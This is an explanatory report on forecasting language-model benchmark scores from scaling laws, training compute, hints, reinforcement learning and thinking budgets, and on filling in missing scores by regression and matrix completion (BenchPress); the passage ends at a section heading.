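A small error in the per-token forecast becomes a much larger error when converted to a score for the whole answer. If the forecast accuracy on a ten-token answer is 0.95 per token and the true value is 0.93, the forecast score is 60% and the real one is 48%. The strict score is often still the one worth forecasting, because someone who needs correct sums has little use for an answer with nine of its ten digits right.

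### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions have a different problem, which changing the metric doesn't fix. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and followed each question in twelve benchmarks through the steps that produce a score.

On ARC-Challenge, the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, rose reliably with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Turning this probability into an accuracy score takes two more steps. The first keeps only the answer options listed in the question and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After that, only 40% of the questions had such a high correlation. The second step, picking the most probable option,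 weakened the correlation further.

The wrong options weaken the link between accuracy and compute, and they cause the same problem for forecasts based on task loss. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, is smoother than accuracy but also depends on the wrong options, so it didn't restore the link with compute.

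A forecaster could also try to predict the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. These tend to rise with the probability of the correct answer, but they vary by several orders of magnitude for any given value of it. The 2024 study leaves open whether such forecasts would work.

It also argues that these fluctuations don't average out over a whole benchmark. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because the correlations are for single questions, and a total score can rise steadily while results on individual questions fluctuate. For example, Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU to within a point.

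### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Several studies have found jumps that strict marking can't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On eight of them, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the same pattern appeared when they measured the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score.

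The threshold in loss was the same for all three models, which makes it simpler than a threshold in model size. Its value of 2.2 applies only to the training text and tokenizer those models used. But a forecaster whose models all have a higher loss can't tell from them where the threshold is.

Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests on which scores rose late are simply harder. They cite RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, on which scores rose from the start. Others blame the format of MMLU, because a model has to learn to answer with a letter before its score can reflect what it knows. The OLMo forecasts partly support this view, because they didn't require models to answer with a letter, and even small models gave a usable trend on MMLU.

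The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and French-English translation among the tasks whose curves still break under continuous metrics. It also questions a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used in 2023 to look for jumps across BIG-bench. The formula would give four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% a value of 8.5, which is below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used for emergence, even though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

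Another explanation is chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated this with hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer sums and one of models that hadn't. The clusters remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss.

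As models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But developers usually train only one model per size, and a single run shows only success or failure. Suppose successful runs score 80%, failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average scores would be 8%, 24%, 48% and 72%, a fairly smooth rise. But a developer with one run at each size might well see 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, a sudden jump. If a run at a larger size failed after a smaller one succeeded, performance would appear to decline.

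Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU. To avoid training large models from scratch many times, they reset the last layers of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and trained it further, using 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, one cluster of models scored near 0% because they didn't give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, which is chance level. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about chance level or higher with every seed. Resetting layers is a substitute for independent training runs, so these results may overstate or understate how much the random seed matters in a normal run.

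In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside models. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. In one task, the model sees a series of digits, then the beginning of the same series again, and has to continue it. The probability of the correct digit stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. The timing varied with the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

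The jump came when parts of the network called attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next prediction, started focusing on the right tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, and the earlier model could then do most of what the later one could. So in this case the ability itself appeared suddenly. But the tasks were very simple and the models were tiny. A broad benchmark draws on many such skills, and if a model learns them at different times, its total score may still rise smoothly.

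### How common is irregular scaling?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks in the study by Gadre and colleagues and plotted each score against the loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction along the way.
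- Noisy: the score improves, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then rises sharply.

These labels describe the range of models in the study and may not last. GPT-4, for example, reversed the decline on hindsight neglect.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and models, and it depends on a strict definition. A task counts as predictable if its score is close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A clean S-curve counts as a breakthrough, even though a forecaster with data from the middle of the curve could extend it. Gadre and colleagues had used only 17 of the 46 tasks for their own forecasts. The figure is a good reason not to expect a smooth curve from a benchmark picked at random, but it doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed in general.

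The same task can also scale differently from one study to another. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks with those from a second study that used some of the same training data. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which presented the questions with a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second study only because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses.

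Even the text on which researchers measure the loss can change the conclusion. To compare models trained on different collections, they need to measure every model's loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues did this for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the shared text was C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was computer code in 100 programming languages.

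Both comparisons used the same models and CoQA scores, and only the horizontal axis changed. The results probably differ because RedPajama contains code, so its models have a low loss on code without being any better at CoQA. Their scores therefore look poor when plotted against that loss. Someone choosing a training collection from such curves could pick either one, depending on the validation text.

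### Getting a signal from models at the floor

If small models fail nearly every question, researchers can give them many attempts at each one. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Researchers have used this method to measure success rates too low for an ordinary test and fit curves to them. The number of attempts needed rises as the success rate falls, and for very hard problems it becomes impractical. Other researchers have trained models on varying amounts of data from the task itself and extrapolated to the case with no task data. Scores on easier benchmarks can also help with forecasting.

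In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run an expert's written solution through the model instead of asking it to solve the problem. At each token, they record how well the model predicted the expert, for instance whether the expert's next token was among its top five guesses. A model that can't find a solution may still recognize the next step of one. They used these measures from early checkpoints to forecast accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. None of the 80 measures they could choose from worked best everywhere, so a forecaster would need some other tests for choosing one.

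Van Adrichem and colleagues keep the original questions and give the model part of the solution. Their hinted scaling laws use a hint level H, where H = 0 is the ordinary benchmark, and three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. At H = 0.3 it hides 70% of them.
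- Logit mixing brings in a stronger model as a teacher. Both models rate every possible next token, and the program adds H times the teacher's ratings to the model's own before it picks one.

For the first two, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution so that the model couldn't just copy it.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. That allowed them to describe both with one formula:

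accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ is the sigmoid. A and B are the upper and lower limits of the sigmoid, and scores stay flat at the floor F until the sigmoid rises above it. For families of released models, C is the logarithm of the number of parameters instead.

To see why this helps, take F = B = 0, A = 1, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −36, which are invented values. The formula then gives:

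| Compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.06% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 18% | 82% | 99% |

On an ordinary test, the first three scores without a hint would be indistinguishable from zero. The scores with hints show how much each tenfold increase in compute adds (β₁) and how much the hint adds (β₂). Here, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 100. With both numbers, the forecaster can set H to 0 and predict the score at 10²³ FLOPs.

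In their main test, Van Adrichem and colleagues applied logit mixing to the Delphi ladder on GSM8K. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and gave it the worked solution. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, they forecast the score of the model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models missed by 13 points.

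They also tried truncation and masking on Delphi and on four families of released models, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam as the benchmarks for the released models. Across all families and benchmarks, the median error for the largest model was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary sigmoid. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts beat the sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons. The sigmoid is a weak baseline when it is fitted only to near-zero scores, as its AIME forecast of nearly 100% shows, but an error of 4.3 points is still good when the smaller models score near zero.

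The method needs more than one training run at each scale. The Delphi forecasts used three seeds for every compute budget below the largest, and their mean error over nine choices of which models to fit was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points with one seed per budget. This difference is to be expected if whether a small model picks up a skill depends on chance, as Zhao and colleagues found.

The evidence is also limited because only one of the five model families, Delphi, was built as a scaling ladder with a single data recipe. On Delphi, masking alone forecast too low over long distances and truncation forecast too high. Their average did well partly because these errors cancelled, which may not happen elsewhere. Logit mixing needs a good teacher model with the same tokenizer, and its forecasts were poor when the teachers came from within the released families.

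The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model, including the largest, scored zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues consider these cases trivial to predict, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance that the large model will fail. It would be useful to know how often hints wrongly suggest that scores will rise.

### More flexible curves

Another response to irregular scaling is to fit a more flexible curve. Broken neural scaling laws, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023, join several power laws with smooth transitions, so they can describe a score that stays flat and then rises, or falls and then recovers. However, the fit can locate a break only if there are measured models on both sides of it.

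Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to extend the curves instead of choosing a formula. They used data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network uses the scores so far, the amount of compute between them and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text to predict later scores, with a range of uncertainty.

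Hu and colleagues gave the forecasting model the first 20% of each new run and used it to predict the rest. Its mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid from loss to score. It was also more accurate than broken scaling laws, including on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and on a model that isn't a pure transformer. Its errors were no larger on 13 tasks left out of its training. The true score fell within its 80% range 77.6% of the time, so its uncertainty estimates were about right.

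Each method had an advantage in this comparison. The sigmoid received the true loss at every later point, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The neural network received the run's own early scores, which the sigmoid didn't use. A version of the network given only those scores, without any token probabilities, still achieved about 90% of the improvement. But an existing program for extending learning curves of all kinds did no better than the sigmoid when given the same scores, so the network seems to have learned something about how language models in particular improve.

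Unlike forecasting with a scaling ladder, this method requires the large model's training run to be under way already, with a fifth of its compute used. The 66 tasks are also all multiple choice. The method can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it can't yet predict how a model 100 times larger would score on a test that today's small models fail.

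## How well does training compute predict scores across different developers' models?

Across developers, training compute predicts average scores over many tasks fairly well and scores on single tasks much less well. Most of the forecasts so far were for models trained with one recipe at increasing scale. Models from different developers can have the same training compute but very different training text, methods and post-training.

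### Extending GPT-3's trend

Lukas Finnveden tried an early version of this in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* in 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out. Finnveden took the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions, rescaled them between chance and a guess at the best possible score, and plotted them against the logarithm of the loss. Plotting them against model size would have been misleading because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed and made them look too good for their size. Finnveden then used the scaling laws of Kaplan et al. to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss.

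OpenAI's average over the benchmarks curved sharply upward at the end. Much of the upward curve came from arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks, while the average category had about 4.5. Finnveden gave each of 11 categories equal weight and got a much straighter line, so the shape of the average depends on how the benchmarks are weighted.

Finnveden forecast that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute (about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs) and would become more likely than not at 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute. Better software might reduce these figures about tenfold.

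Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, was the first test on another developer's model. In the 2022 follow-up, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, PaLM's average score was right on the trend. Common sense and reading were also on their trend lines, but SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests) was above its line, and question answering and sentence completion were below theirs. Finnveden didn't rely much on the average because its weighting was arbitrary and two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the line.

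The estimates of compute now look too high. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a better balance between model size and the amount of training text reaches the same loss with less compute, and methods and data have improved a lot since. In 2020, Finnveden thought methods could well become 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute. Ho estimates from OpenAI's models that efficiency on MMLU rose by a factor of 2 to 5 per year, which compounds to a factor of 32 to about 3,000 over five years.

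### A backtest on many models

David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI used MMLU and BIG-bench scores for 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute.

To compare models with different ratios of text to parameters, Owen first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from N and D. Owen then calculated the model's scaled compute, which is how much compute an optimally balanced model would need to reach that loss. For example, GPT-3 was trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, but its scaled compute is 1.9 × 10²³ by the corrected Hoffmann formula. The adjustment corrects for an inefficient split between parameters and text, but not for differences in the quality of developers' text and methods.

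Owen backtested a sigmoid that predicts score from scaled compute. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the harder BIG-bench tasks, the mean error was about 6 points when forecasting one order of magnitude of compute ahead, and it grew for forecasts further ahead. The method also needed some models whose scores had already risen above the floor.

Scores on single tasks were much harder to predict. Over half the tasks had errors below 10%, but errors on some, especially multiple-choice tasks, were far larger. Even so, the forecasts were clearly better than guessing or using each task's past average. Owen suggests that some earlier studies found scores unpredictable partly because they had only a few models.

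If the trend continued, Owen expected models to reach 80% on BIG-bench, the human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of scaled compute, with a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶. So even for an average score, the compute needed to reach a given level was uncertain by nearly a factor of ten.

### Why newer models get more from the same compute

Researchers often describe better software as a multiplier on compute:

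effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a score rises by 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and software efficiency triples each year. After two years, software is nine times as efficient, which raises the score by about 11 points with no extra compute. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the gain would be 24 points. A forecaster therefore needs to know the rate of improvement, but estimates of it vary widely.

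*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress that agree fairly well, at about 3 to 4 times per year, but the error bars across the full set Ho collected run from 1.1 to 300 times per year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about 10 times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the AI risk research institute MIRI, estimates 60 times per year using only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar compute and finds gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units per year on its general capability scale.

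A curve fitted to many developers' models also tends to attribute gains from better software to compute, because the largest models are usually among the newest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute of notable models has grown 4.1 times per year. If software also improves threefold each year, effective compute grows about twelvefold, and a curve fitted to compute alone will be roughly 1.8 times too steep. It may still forecast well while both trends continue, but it would be badly wrong for a developer who scales up an old training method, or if compute growth sped up and software progress did not.

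Some software improvements matter more at larger scale, which makes it harder to correct for a model's release date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that Kaplan et al. also tested. According to Ho's account, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The two designs' curves have different slopes, and extending them to 10²³ FLOPs gives an efficiency advantage of more than 20,000 times, though that is a very long extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸.

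Ho thinks most of the improvement comes from better data. Developers now filter web text heavily, write synthetic text for particular skills, and use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so a distilled model can score far higher than any curve fitted to models trained from scratch would predict.

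### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise a score by preparing the model for the kind of question in the benchmark. They might include question-and-answer text in the first stage of training, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. This isn't cheating, and it is different from leaking the test questions into the training data.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect on 56 models that hadn't gone through post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted

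accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

Here r is the chance level, c is the point where scores start to rise, and "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same extra training before the test. This training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. Afterward, the difference between old and new models was small and not statistically significant.

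Two further experiments support their explanation. Training only the older models on these tasks recreated a gap of about the same size. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, which doesn't require them to answer with a letter. A large gap appeared when the same questions were rewritten in MMLU's letter format, so the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't seem to know more.

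Compute predicted scores much better after the models had received the same extra training. Before that training, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores. After training on 64,000 examples, it explained 95%, and scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs instead of 10²². The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families, which had looked very different before, then followed nearly the same trend.

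However, this predicts a model's score after special training for the test, and most people want to forecast the released model's score. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the study can't show how much of the later progress has the same cause. It does suggest that estimates of software progress based on benchmarks partly measure better test preparation.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. It can change scores a lot while hardly changing total compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that this stage took 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only 3.75% of the compute of its first stage of training. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.)

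Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to this stage alone:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The horizontal axis shows C, the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, on a logarithmic scale, with the starting model and training problems held fixed. R is the share of attempts that succeed on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training collection. R starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling A. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed for half of the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

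With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 61%, C_mid = 4,000 hours and B = 1, the success rate is 41% after 4,000 hours, 53% after 16,000, 58% after 50,000 and 59% after 100,000.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 hours to 45,000. These are good results, but each is a short extrapolation within a single run. As the invented example shows, the score may change very little over the last doubling, which makes the final score easy to predict.

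The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings. Two developers who start from the same model and use the same number of GPU-hours could therefore get scores many points apart.

A curve fitted to scores on one kind of problem can't be relied on to predict scores on another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell. Cheng and colleagues also fitted sigmoids and straight lines to benchmark scores against the logarithm of GPU-hours or training steps. How well the curves predicted later scores depended on the mix of training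 problems and on the test.

Developers now put much more compute into post-training. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who relied on total training compute would have wrongly predicted that GPT-5 would score lower than GPT-4.5.

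### Thinking time

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their scores depend on how much of it the evaluator allows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for this, which it credits to work by Snell and colleagues in 2024:

accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

The horizontal axis is the number of tokens the model generates while answering. Training compute isn't a variable because the model is already trained. If a model scores 40% with 1,000 tokens and 50% with 4,000, the formula predicts 60% with 16,000. It also predicts 100% with about 4 million, so it can only hold over a limited range.

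The range over which raising the token limit improves accuracy can be quite short. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, with token limits from 500 to 16,000. At 500 tokens they scored 28% and 25%. Each increase in the limit helped less than the one before, and beyond 12,000 tokens accuracy fell. Both models are from early 2025, and 60 problems are too few to locate the peak exactly, so the 12,000-token figure isn't a reliable guide to newer models.

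On tests of factual knowledge, longer thinking often barely improves accuracy. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because they often couldn't finish reasoning within the lower limit.

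A table of scores from different developers mixes results from different thinking budgets and training recipes. A forecast for a mathematics benchmark is incomplete unless it specifies the thinking budget.

### Forecasting the best score for a given budget

One way to deal with this variation is to forecast the best score that developers can realistically reach with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this with about 5,000 existing results from public leaderboards and more than 2,000 new ones. It plots the scores of post-trained models against the logarithm of their pretraining compute. Hundreds of models may have the same pretraining compute because they share a base model.

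The researchers fitted a sigmoid that should have 98% of models on or below it. The fitting rule penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up toward the best models. They didn't fit the curve to the very highest scores because these can be anomalous. For example, Benchmaxx, built on Llama 3.2 1B, scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%.

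| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs | On later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Moved up at first |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Moved up |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

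To test the boundaries, the researchers divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to the models from one period and checked it on those from the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models on or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

This result has three limitations. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share was off by 2.2 points, but a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6. The tests also covered only amounts of compute already seen in the earlier period, so they show that the boundary holds over time but not that it extends to larger models. Finally, many of the models counted as new were versions of old base models. Llama 3 8B, for instance, was the base of more than 100 models in every period.

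A harder test used about 2,400 models that weren't on the leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old boundaries were still upper limits on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were on MATH, where the boundary rose, mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

In a separate analysis by model size and date, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose over the whole period from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOPs, the same budget as in the table. The table's 53.9% for MATH is therefore probably far too low for a model trained now, while its 56.3% for MMLU-Pro may still be about right.

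Post-training explains much of this difference. Before post-training, models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Similarly, among the leading companies' models with known compute, GPQA scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME exam did not.

### What a forecaster can do with compute alone

Forecasters often lack compute figures for the strongest models because leading developers rarely publish them. Ho adds that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Outside estimates help, but if a score rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, an estimate that is off by a factor of three adds nearly 6 points of error. That is as large as the average error in Owen's backtest.

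With a decent estimate of training compute, a forecaster can reasonably predict the average score over many tasks about one order of magnitude of compute ahead, or an upper limit for scores on a knowledge test. The upper limit is a poor forecast for a particular model because nearly all models score below it, some far below. For mathematics, even the upper limit has to be refitted as new models come out. Forecasting one model's score on one test also requires some information about how good that model is for its compute, and its scores on other tests are the most direct source.

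## How is a score on one benchmark predicted from scores on others?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a forecaster can estimate a model's missing score from the scores it already has. The simplest way is to fit a line to the scores of many models on two benchmarks. Matrix completion instead estimates the missing scores in a whole table of models and benchmarks. A recent method of this kind typically comes within about 5 points of the published score. Its errors are much larger for some models, and it can't predict scores on a new benchmark that has no scores yet.

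### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database, which compare only the order in which two tests place the models. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a score from another category is nearly as good a guide as one from the same category.

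Part of this agreement comes from comparing very old models with very new ones. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which raises its correlations with other tests with a similar range. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and over such a short period two tests may well rank models differently. The overall figure of 0.73 therefore probably overstates how well one test can distinguish two models released in the same month. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

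### Regression on related tests

A rank correlation can't be used to forecast a score in points. For that, a forecaster can take the models that have scores on both tests and fit a line through them, usually after converting the scores to logits. Suppose the line is

logit(score on B) = −0.5 + 1.2 × logit(score on A)

A model that scores 80% on test A has a logit of 1.39. The line gives a logit of 1.16 for test B, which is a score of 76%.

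A forecaster can make one prediction from each of several related benchmarks and average them, giving more weight to the benchmarks that fit best. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried this with up to seven related benchmarks per prediction. They fitted a separate line for each because two benchmarks often had only 5 to 12 models in common, too few to fit one equation with many coefficients. The median error was about 4.7 points, but the method made no prediction for about one in six of the scores they had hidden because there was too little related data.

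Small samples also make some benchmarks look more closely related than they are. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, 127 of 132 benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.85 with some other benchmark, but that counts only each benchmark's best match out of many candidates. When only five models have scores on both of two unrelated benchmarks, there is about a 7% chance of a correlation that strong, positive or negative. A benchmark compared with 20 unrelated candidates would therefore have about a three in four chance of at least one such match.

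Scores on GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, and WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the web, had a correlation of 0.99. Only five models had scores on both, all among the strongest available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the correlation mostly reflects which models were in the sample.

### Filling in a table of scores

Matrix completion uses all the known scores at once, in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In the simplest version, each model has a single strength, each test has an offset for how easy it is, and the two add up on the logit scale:

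logit(score) = model strength + test offset

Suppose earlier models have shown that tests A, B and C have offsets of +1, 0 and −1, so A is the easiest. A new model scores 88% on A, which is a logit of 2.0. Its strength must be 2.0 − 1, or 1.0, and the other two scores follow:

| Test | Offset | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (known) | +1 | 2.0 | 88% |
| B (predicted) | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| C (predicted) | −1 | 0.0 | 50% |

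If the model then scores 80% on test B, that implies a strength of 1.4. Averaging the two estimates gives 1.2, which raises the forecast for C to 55%.

Real models are often better at some subjects than others, but in this version a model that is stronger than another on one test must be stronger on every test. A low-rank correction allows for these differences by giving each model and each test one or more extra numbers, called factors, and adding their product to the prediction.

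Suppose there is one factor, and the new model's value on it is 0.8. Test B has a weight of +0.5 on that factor and test C has a weight of −0.5. The correction is 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.4 for B and −0.4 for C, so the forecast rises from 73% to 80% for B and falls from 50% to 40% for C. A model with the same strength but a value of −0.8 would get the opposite corrections.

An algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, and researchers only afterward interpret what each factor stands for. They must choose the number of factors, called the rank. With too few factors, the method misses real differences between models, and with too many, it fits noise.

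### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a matrix completion method called BenchPress. They collected scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. The scores covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks but filled only 7.6% of the model-by-benchmark table. They then merged near-duplicates, because predicting a model's score from the same model at a slightly different setting would be too easy, and dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8 models. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the smaller table.

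BenchPress fills in the rest in five steps:

1. It converts percentage scores to logits.
2. It standardizes each benchmark by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model, whether scores on that test vary a lot or a little.
3. It calculates an offset for each model and each benchmark from their average standardized scores.
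4. It fits two factors to the differences that remain.
5. It adds everything up and converts the result back to the original scale.

For model m and benchmark b, the standardized prediction is

prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the model's two factors and v₁ and v₂ are the benchmark's. To find them, the program starts with random values. It holds the benchmarks' factors fixed and calculates the best ones for the models, then holds the models' factors fixed and does the same for the benchmarks, and repeats this many times. BenchPress averages the results of ten random starts.

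Including the offsets, the program fits three numbers for each model and three for each benchmark, 651 in total. That is about one for every four known scores, enough to fit a good deal of noise. The program therefore penalizes large factors, which keeps the corrections small unless the data clearly support them.

### Why two factors?

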